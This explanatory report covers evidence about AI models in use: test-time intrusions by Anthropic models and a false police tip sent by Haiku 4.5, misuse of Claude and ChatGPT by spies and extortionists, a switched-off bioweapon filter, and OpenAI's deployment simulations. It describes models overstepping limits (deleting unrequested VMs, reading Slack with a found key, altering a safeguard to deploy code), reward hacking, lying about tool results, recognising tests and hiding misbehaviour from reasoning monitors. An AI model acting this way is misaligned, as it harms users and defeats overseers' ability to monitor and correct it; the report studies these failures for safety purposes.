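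Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not banned forms altogether. The police system marked the model's tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, more than ten weeks after the model sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable.

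Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, so Anthropic was testing a released model internally. Anthropic found the tip almost three weeks after announcing the results of its search of 481 million transcripts, which shows the limits of looking for one kind of failure. That search began by looking for internet access, and its published result concerned incidents as severe as the four intrusions. A false witness statement involves no intrusion, but it could still have wasted detectives' time or misled a victim's family. Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

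### Faulty tests or faulty models?

There is a good case for blaming the tests. Anthropic's four intrusions would not have happened if someone had checked the internet connection. The instructions never stated which systems the models could attack, and some of the exercises had become impossible. In the British exercise, some instructions wrongly implied that the agent could succeed only by exceeding the intended limits. Anthropic had also deliberately switched off safeguards that customers can't remove. It later ran Claude Fable 5's hacking filters on the first three incidents and found that the filters would have blocked all three.

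Clearer instructions can make a large difference. In the UK institute's later tests of GPT-6 Astra, an explicit ban on using the internet almost eliminated attacks outside the exercise. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outside testers to tell a model that it should not access the internet, instead of stating that it has no access, and to confirm that each exercise has a solution. These precautions take little effort, and the incidents suggest that testers should have taken them earlier.

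But a faulty test explains how the models reached real systems better than it explains what they did there. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. In the British exercise, agents sometimes overstepped even when they had the information to solve the task as intended. Haiku 4.5 had no hacking task, and a reasonably careful person would not need a rule against inventing evidence in a murder case. Models also behaved differently in the same simulated exercise. Sonnet 5 took severely harmful actions in 12% of runs, and Mythos 5 did so in 82%.

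Anthropic's training records provide more direct evidence of a flaw in Mythos 5. The company trained two versions of the model, only one of which practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. Staff found the version without this practice more usable, and Anthropic released it despite its slightly worse alignment scores. Anthropic now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake.

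In a later experiment, researchers gave a wider range of such tasks to a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training. Its average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The test was simulated and an AI model did the scoring, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Still, the difference shows that training affects how a model responds to the same faulty test. Anthropic has not found a single root cause.

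Training environments can have the same defects as tests. During a month-long review in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using to train its models. The problems ranged from broken tasks to tasks that rewarded cheating. A model that repeatedly practises on broken tasks may learn to look for a way around any obstacle, so part of the flaw in the models may come from mistakes in how their training was set up.

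On balance, the evidence supports Anthropic's September explanation over its July one. Anthropic's four intrusions would not have happened without the configuration mistakes, but the models' behaviour made the intrusions much worse. The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5, which behaved similarly in tests run by two organisations.

It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary users. Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and its released models have safeguards that the tested ones lacked. However, several models often tried to cross the boundary in the sandbox test, which involved ordinary programming work. Since the incidents, Anthropic has added its three new scenarios to its standard pre-release tests and is adapting its evaluations to include runs with thousands of steps and several agents.

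Users outside laboratories also often make mistakes when setting up a task. They give agents vague instructions, connect them to the wrong account or ask for something that turns out to be impossible. Someone who asks an agent to tidy their inbox probably won't check every boundary before it starts, as a professional tester can.

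## What does misuse after release show that earlier testing did not?

Red teaming before release can show that a model will help with something harmful if a skilled tester pushes it, but not whether anyone wants that help, what they would use it for, or whether their plan would work. AI companies learn about these things through *threat intelligence*, which means investigating the people who misuse their models. Criminals may have no interest in a jailbreak that took an expert a week to find, and a serious operation may include requests that no tester would consider harmful.

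### Spies and extortionists

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, covert propaganda, surveillance, fraud, attempts to misuse biology, work on conventional weapons, and *distillation*, which here means collecting a model's answers without permission to train another model.

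In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting the stolen data. AI agents also checked whether security products recognised the group's malware, and kept altering it until the products no longer did. Defenders normally slow an attacker down each time they learn to recognise a tool, and Anthropic argues that automation could remove that advantage. The group benefited from how quickly it could check and alter its malware, which a test of whether a model can write malware would not measure.

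Another case involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The criminals also stole their victims' login keys for AI services and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A red team working from its own account would not reproduce this, because the stolen key made the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer.

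According to the Associated Press (2026), Anthropic said it had blocked each of the malicious activities it identified. By then, however, the espionage group had already copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency, and the extortionists had taken more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. Banning an account stops further help from the model but doesn't recover stolen data.

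It is also hard to tell how much of the damage was due to Claude. Anthropic tries to judge how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of each operation, but unlike developers' pre-release uplift studies, these estimates have no comparison group. ShinyHunters has carried out several large thefts before, so its affiliates would probably have managed some of these operations without AI.

The biological cases may be the most important because, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, evidence on this risk had come mostly from research settings. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Red teaming can't provide this kind of evidence of intent. But an attempt doesn't show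 that the model brought anyone closer to a weapon.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

A few striking cases can't show what attackers usually do, so for *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched the techniques used to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

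They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Someone who had built working malware with Claude but not yet used it might then score zero. Adding the parts gives such cases a score above zero. The score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

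Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) draws three main conclusions from the study:

1. Attackers are using AI in ways that make them more dangerous, particularly in the later and more difficult stages of an attack. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.
2. Attacks are becoming more autonomous, so it is harder to identify the most dangerous attackers by the signs that security teams traditionally use. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used only about 20.
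3. MITRE ATT&CK doesn't fully capture what makes these attackers dangerous. It has no entry for using an AI agent to link the stages of an attack together with little human input.

Counting the techniques an attacker uses can understate the danger. A state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. Its operators stood out because they had built a system in which Claude carried out most of the attack by itself. A pre-release test that checks one hacking technique at a time could underestimate such an attacker for the same reason.

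Most of the accounts used AI for preparation. About 67% used it to write malware, while only 6.5% used it for *lateral movement*, which means moving between systems inside a network they had already entered. The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

The rise from 33% to 56% is harder to interpret because, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, better detection may explain part of it. For detection to explain all of it, with the real mix of attackers unchanged, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.6 times better at catching higher-risk attackers relative to low-risk ones. That would be a large improvement in six months, so detection probably isn't the full explanation.

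But the study included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so a change in which accounts had good records could have a similar effect. The most common techniques also hardly changed between the two halves. Attackers probably did start using AI in more dangerous ways, but the study is weak evidence of how much the danger grew.

It also can't show how common cyber misuse is. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Those bans covered every kind of violation, including use of Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

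### Propaganda that few people noticed

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. Much of what the centre published seems to have been the employees' own research rather than AI-generated text (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

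The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, but mainly to write progress reports for a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A test of whether ChatGPT refuses to write propaganda would miss this, because a progress report is an ordinary office task. The reports gave investigators useful information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

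They are weaker evidence that the campaigns worked, since people writing to their boss have a reason to exaggerate. Still, Antoniuk reports that some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials, and OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. They also easily produced large numbers of social media comments with ChatGPT, but these appeared to draw little attention. A red team would probably count each comment as a failure of the model's safeguards, whether or not anyone noticed it.

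### A safeguard that wasn't running

People who test a safeguard normally assume that it is switched on. Anthropic uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons. In a May 2025 account of these protections, the company cited evidence from large-scale red teaming and said its staff individually vetted the users it exempted from the classifiers.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed a large gap in this protection. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors' screening was too weak to keep out someone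 who wanted to build a weapon.

The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers had no sign that anything was wrong. More red teaming of the classifiers would not necessarily have helped, because they could perform well in every test and still do nothing on these platforms. A developer could catch such a gap by regularly testing every way people can access the model with a harmless message that the classifier should recognise.

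Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from contractors doing red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of the conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses.

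This is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have given them what they needed. Even if the 30 transcripts that staff read were all innocent, up to about 34 of the 378 could have been harmful (at 95% confidence). It may also be impossible to tell from a transcript whether a red-teamer is only pretending to want a weapon.

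Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It believes that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes weeks of sustained use (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). thezvi (2026) objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that someone stuck on a single step might need only one good answer. The objection is fair, but that person would also have had to find work with a vendor and be able to complete the other steps. The gap therefore probably did no harm, though the review alone is too limited to establish this.

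The discovery also made Anthropic think it was more likely to have similar undiscovered problems. Its previous risk report, from February 2026, did not cover the feedback platforms, and the company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

### Misuse that companies don't see or don't publish

Threat intelligence covers only the misuse a company detects, which probably over-represents careless attackers. Some campaigns consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic caught several attacks on its customers only by examining many requests over time. This is one reason it plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days and uses Clio to look for coordinated abuse. Some discoveries still depend on outsiders. Anthropic learned from a tip that a few contractors had obtained a key giving them unauthorised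 access to its models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable.

A company also sees only what happens on its own services. An attacker may plan an operation with one company's model and carry it out with another's, or use a downloadable model that no company can monitor. OpenAI could read the Russian operators' progress reports, but it had no similar record of what they did elsewhere.

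Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse, so they are useful for learning about new methods but not for judging which kinds of misuse are most common. Companies may also prefer to publish cases in which their investigators succeeded. Anthropic's disclosure of the feedback gap is a welcome exception, made partly to prompt other developers to look for the same problem.

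These limits make an absence of cases hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger protections against hacking. The protections may well have worked, but the models were available for only part of the period, and Anthropic restricted Mythos to approved users. Skilled attackers might also have gone undetected.

### Turning cases into tests and classifiers

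The study of banned accounts has already changed how Anthropic looks for misuse. Guru and colleagues explain that the company is expanding its classifiers to catch the techniques most associated with high risk scores. It is also developing ways to detect an agent that carries out many stages of an attack by itself, which MITRE ATT&CK doesn't cover. On its most capable models, Anthropic now blocks some requests as they arrive, such as requests for help with ransomware. Security professionals often need similar help for legitimate reasons, so the company has a verification programme that lets them continue their work.

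Developers can use the same cases to improve their tests before the next release. They can keep an attacker's goal and sequence of steps, replace the victims with a simulated network, and check whether the safeguards recognise the sequence as well as the individual requests. To cover cases like the stolen keys, they can also run the attack from an established customer's account. Each test also needs examples of legitimate security work, because otherwise a classifier could pass by blocking every request, including those from defenders.

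Tests built this way tend to cover mainly methods that people have already been caught using. To look further ahead, Anthropic studies the hacking abilities of its most capable model before making it widely available. It also shares findings from its investigations with other companies, which can then test for a new method before it appears on their own services.

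## Can past conversations predict how a new model will behave?

Deployment simulation tests an unreleased model by replaying conversations people had with the previous model. When Williams and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5 series, it correctly predicted the direction of most large changes in behaviour. But a few of its forecasts were badly wrong, and for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

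### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose a company wants to replace model Y with model X. The method has five steps:

1. The company picks user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discards the rest.
2. Model X writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of failure that are not yet on the company's list.
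4. The company adds any important new kinds to the list and fixes the grader's instructions for each one. The share of replies that the grader flags becomes the forecast.
5. After releasing X, the company runs the same graders on real conversations with it. It checks whether the list missed an important failure, whether each known failure became more or less common as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were.

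If the company rewrote the graders' instructions after release, it couldn't tell whether a difference between the forecast and the later measurement came from the model or from the new wording. Keeping the instructions fixed avoids this problem, but it can also hide failures that the graders consistently miss. A grader that misses half of all failures in the simulation will probably miss about half in real use too, so the forecast could match the later measurement even though both are only about half the true rate.

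### What OpenAI set out to forecast

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, from two weeks in March 2026, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out any with attached files.

The graders looked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm. Most of the others involved dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work the model hadn't done, inventing a tool's results, or repeatedly asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task.

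The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers *preregistered* their forecasts, publicly recording them and the scoring rules before looking at the outcomes. They filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed a revised set on 20 April, when people had been using GPT-5.4 for weeks. The team didn't look at the real failure rates until the next day, so the revised forecasts were blind, though made after release.

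### Will a failure become more or less common?

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know which failures are likely to get worse. Challenging Prompts, the hard cases OpenAI already used for launch decisions, correctly predicted the direction of only 7 of the 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold in the rate of disallowed content. Simulation correctly predicted 12. Its one error was for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies.

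Simulation's lead comes from only five cases, three of them about extremist content. It forecast extremist content in only about 1 or 2 of every 100,000 replies. At rates that low, one or two flagged replies can change whether the forecast goes up or down, so some of these successes may have been luck.

Simulation had no advantage on smaller changes. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, simulation gave 8 correct predictions and the hard prompts gave 9, both not much better than chance. These mistakes matter less because a small change would rarely alter a developer's decision.

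A bigger problem is that a developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot, only which changes the simulation predicts. In the published figures for disallowed content, simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 cases, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of them. This is still a good result, and it is a fairer guide to how useful the method would be in practice.

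### How close were the forecast rates?

Simulation also gives an actual rate for each failure, which lets developers judge how serious a change would be. Williams and colleagues measure the error as a ratio, always dividing the larger number by the smaller:

error = max(forecast ÷ observed, observed ÷ forecast)

A perfect forecast has an error of 1, and a forecast of twice or half the real rate has an error of 2. For calculator hacking, in which a model passes off arithmetic done in the browser as a web search, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the observed rate was 35.2. The error was 35.2 ÷ 1.7, or about 21.

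Subtracting the observed rate from the forecast can be a misleading way to judge accuracy. The calculator-hacking forecast was off by 33.5 per 100,000. The forecast for concealed uncertainty, in which a model presents doubtful information as certain, was off by 92.2 (339.0 forecast, 246.8 observed). But that forecast was only about 1.4 times the observed rate, so it would have given OpenAI a roughly correct idea of the problem.

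A ratio doesn't work if one of the counts is zero. Williams and colleagues therefore add half a failure to each count and one to the number of replies. With this adjustment, no failures in 100,000 replies becomes a rate of about 0.5 per 100,000.

The table compares some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that each failure will be as common as it was with GPT-5.2. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

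| Failure | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
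| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The method worked best when forecasting how often a model would lie about tools. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. A developer who had that forecast before release could have tried to fix the problem or warned users about it.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across all three releases. The forecasts and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The rates range from less than 1 to several hundred per 100,000, so without the logarithmic scale the most common failures would dominate the result.

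A high correlation is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because some failures are always much more common than others. A forecaster can get one just by knowing that models invent facts more often than they praise extremists. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88. Using GPT-5.2's old rates unchanged as the forecasts gives about 0.87.

### Why simulation lost to a forecast of no change

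The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would beat the assumption of no change for GPT-5.4. For this comparison they used a score based on how surprising the real result would be if the forecast were correct. If *p* is the forecast rate and *q* is the observed rate, the score is

−[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

A lower score is better. For fabricated facts, simulation scored about 0.0228 and GPT-5.2's old rate scored about 0.0218, making simulation worse by 0.0010. The researchers averaged this difference across the 20 failures. Simulation did better on 11 of them, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66).

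This happened partly because many failures were about as common with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.2. Nine of the 20 rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, so assuming no change was already fairly accurate for them. Simulation also has some errors that don't depend on how much the model has changed, such as those caused by an unrealistic environment. Judged by the ratio error, simulation was more accurate than the no-change assumption on only 3 of the nine rates that changed little, but on 8 of the 11 that changed more.

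The score also gives most weight to failures that are common or badly forecast, so a few of them largely decided the result. Simulation lost 0.0010 on fabricated facts and 0.0006 on calculator hacking, and gained 0.0010 on lying about tools. The differences add up to a loss of about 0.0006. Without fabricated facts, simulation would have come out slightly ahead.

An error in the preregistration originally hid this loss. The researchers had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000, when it was really 267.7. This made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was, and simulation appeared to score better on average, though the difference was not statistically significant. After the correction, the assumption of no change had the better average score. To their credit, Williams and colleagues published both the original and corrected results.

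Simulation beat estimates from hard prompts on 6 of 9 kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as a confirmed result, because they had corrected another mistake after seeing the outcomes. The hard-prompt estimates were also fairly easy to beat, because the researchers converted test scores into real-world rates by fitting a line for each failure to data from just three earlier models. For example, GPT-5.4 made no errors on the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so this method forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4.

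Simulation is still useful despite the failed comparison, because a developer that assumes no change will never be warned that a new model is worse. That warning is the main reason to test the model. But the result suggests that a developer should start from the old model's rates and depart from them mainly when the simulation predicts a large change.

### Calculator hacking

Williams and colleagues knew of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic during the period they studied. This was calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) that first appeared in GPT-5.1.

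When researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release, their automated audit found the model's habit of misusing its browser, so OpenAI could have discovered it before release. The old conversations didn't need to contain examples of this habit. They supplied ordinary requests, and GPT-5.1 misused its browser when responding to some of them.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) also found the habit at a similar rate when GPT-5.1 replied to much older public conversations instead of OpenAI's private ones.

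This is encouraging, but it is one success, involving a fairly common failure that the researchers already knew about when they ran the audit. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, so that release provides no evidence on whether simulation would have caught one.

Simulation then badly underestimated how common the same habit would be in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2 had done it 11.0 times per 100,000 replies. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7, which would have meant the problem had almost disappeared, but it was actually about three times as common as in GPT-5.2. In 700,000 replies, the forecast rate would produce about 12 cases and the actual rate about 246. A developer relying on the forecast might have decided that the problem no longer needed attention.

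### An unrealistic environment or different conversations?

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't behave like the real product; for example, its web browser might return different results. The forecast can also be wrong because people talk to the new model differently from how they talked to the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after GPT-5.4's release, in which the model replied to users' real conversations with it.

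This second simulation uses the same model and conversations as real use, so it should give almost the same failure rates if the environment is perfectly realistic. Any large difference from real use must therefore come mainly from the environment. The two simulations share the same model and environment, so the difference between them shows the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's.

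A forecast can look good even when the simulation has serious problems, because errors can partly cancel out. Suppose a failure occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies in real use. The simulation with GPT-5.4's conversations gives a rate of 10, so the simulated environment makes the rate three times too low. The original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's older conversations, was 15, so the older conversations raised the estimate by a factor of 1.5. The forecast is therefore wrong by a factor of only 2.

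For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of about 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, which they have since corrected.

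This is fairly good news, because a company can make its software more realistic but can't control what people will ask. Until the software improves, one very large error makes the other forecasts harder to trust. OpenAI points out that when a simulation predicts a sharp rise in some failure, developers may not know whether the model is worse or the simulation is faulty.

The effect of conversations changing over time may be easier to reduce. Williams and colleagues took conversations from a long period, partly to cover seasonal changes in use. They later concluded that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

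### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on what their tools return, and the files and websites they used last month may have since changed. The developer also can't safely connect an unreleased model to live systems, because it might leak data or cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have another AI model play the part of the tools. When the agent sends a command, this *tool simulator* writes a plausible result. Williams and colleagues gave it four kinds of help:

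- **The original run.** If the new agent repeats an earlier command, the simulator can return the same result, including temporary faults. This is useful because unexpected tool failures often trigger misbehaviour.
- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator can run many commands on a separate copy and report what actually happens.
- **Examples from other runs.** A searchable database shows what each tool's responses usually look like.
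- **Read-only access to online services.** The simulator can look up information without changing anything.

They tested this on about 120,000 coding runs that OpenAI employees had done with GPT-5.4, using GPT-5.5 as the new agent. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was given the beginning of a run with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. When the simulation ran without the extra help, the judge picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases. With all four kinds of help, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

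A simulation can be realistic and still give the wrong failure rate, so the researchers also had GPT-5.4 redo its earlier work in simulation. The simulated rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. This is stronger evidence than the judge's verdicts, but it comes from an old model repeating tasks it had already done. If a new model takes a very different approach, the record of the original run becomes less useful and the simulator has to invent more.

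A better judge may also detect flaws that GPT-5.4 missed. OpenAI reports that in later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it mistook simulated runs for real ones 42% of the time when Sol was also the agent and 42.6% when Astra was. The agents and tasks had changed too, so these results don't show that the simulator got worse, but its runs were no longer indistinguishable from real ones.

### How OpenAI has used it since

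OpenAI first published experimental estimates of this kind with GPT-5.4. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested it by replaying recent GPT-5.4 conversations. In *GPT 5.5*, outside commentator thezvi considered the results "a wash" overall. The new model pretended to be human and gave overconfident answers more often, but it invented tool results and presented partial answers as complete less often.

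For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI addressed one cause of the earlier failure by simulating both Sol and GPT-5.5 on the same old conversations and comparing the two simulations. If an unrealistic environment makes a failure look 30% too rare for both models, the ratio between them will still be correct. The errors won't cancel if the environment affects one model more than the other, which could happen when only one of them has a behavior that depends on a particular tool.

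From this comparison, OpenAI predicted that Sol would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5. It expected disallowed sexual content to rise by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed responses about mental health to fall by about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. It saw no calculator hacking. OpenAI treated a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. It did not adjust for testing many kinds of failure, so one or two of the changes it reported may be due to chance.

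OpenAI has done less well on the fifth step, checking forecasts after release. It changed its simulation so much after GPT-5.5's release that it couldn't fairly compare the earlier forecasts with what happened. It said it would prioritize such checks for future releases. A developer that keeps improving its method will often face this problem, but it could save a copy of the old version and use it to score the old forecasts.

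A less formal check covered Sol's behaviour as a coding agent. The simulation predicted that Sol would carry out seriously harmful or unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model. In one real case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, and later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost.

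Simulation can reveal cases like this before they do any damage. In one simulated coding task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without permission. In another task, it changed a safeguard so it could deploy unreviewed code. Astra did better than Sol overall, but the graders flagged it more often for searching for login details, which gives OpenAI a specific problem to work on.

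OpenAI made all of these forecasts about its own models. Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to find out how well public conversations predict their models' behaviour.

### What old conversations can't show

Even a perfect simulation would miss the rarest failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so developers still need red teaming and tests that focus on dangerous situations.

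New abilities are another problem, because past conversations contain few examples of their use. If a chatbot gains the ability to make payments, collecting more of its old conversations won't help much, since users had no reason to ask it to pay anyone. Developers can get some relevant examples by having employees use the new model first. OpenAI took some of the coding tasks it replayed for GPT-5.6 Sol from employees' work with an earlier version of the same model. But employees may use a new ability differently from the public.

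Simulation also replaces only one reply, so the earlier replies in the conversation still come from the old model. If a new model encourages a user's false belief a little more in every message, the belief might grow stronger over 50 messages of real use. In the simulation, the old model's more careful replies have kept the belief from growing, so the new model's one reply may look fairly harmless. The method would probably have detected the flattery in GPT-4o's April 2025 update, which was often obvious in a single reply, but it is poorly suited to predicting delusions that can develop over months.

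Newer models may also recognise simulations more often. GPT-5.2 had difficulty telling replayed chats from real ones, but Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that the awareness Astra mentioned doesn't explain its better result, but it doesn't rule out an effect from awareness that Astra didn't write down.

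Many of the graders also depend on the chain of thought. For example, they count a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that it knows the information is untrue. If a future model kept inventing facts but stopped writing in its reasoning that they were untrue, the measured rate would fall both in the simulation and in real use. The forecast would appear accurate even though neither measurement had detected the problem. This concern is realistic because OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning.

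## Who outside the companies can study models in use, and what must companies report?

OpenAI could check its forecasts because it had records of how people used both the old model and the new one. Outside researchers usually don't have such records, so they rely on public data and whatever a company decides to share. The law has begun to require companies to report incidents, but only severe ones, and the reports mostly stay confidential.

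### What companies publish about real use

Only the companies hold the logs of what users ask, internal failure reports and the results of most internal tests. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) argues that the companies also have reasons to keep this material to themselves. For example, a log that shows a chatbot manipulating people could help someone who is suing the company.

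To find out what gets published, Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They kept about half, those with words such as "safety", "risk" or "evaluation" in the title or abstract. They then used an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort each into one of eight categories, such as alignment, testing and evaluation, or risks after deployment. They counted papers by share of authorship, so a paper with half its authors at OpenAI counts as half an OpenAI paper.

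Company papers clustered in alignment and in testing and evaluation, which Strauss and colleagues regard mainly as work done before deployment. Risks after deployment got little attention across the papers. A separate keyword search of all the papers found high-risk subjects in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The table lists the subjects with the most papers, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

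| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Sycophancy, persuasion, addictiveness and reward hacking | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |

Companies published relatively little on medicine and misinformation. But they devoted about twice as large a share of their research to models inventing facts as universities did. Neither group paid much attention to how models influence their users.

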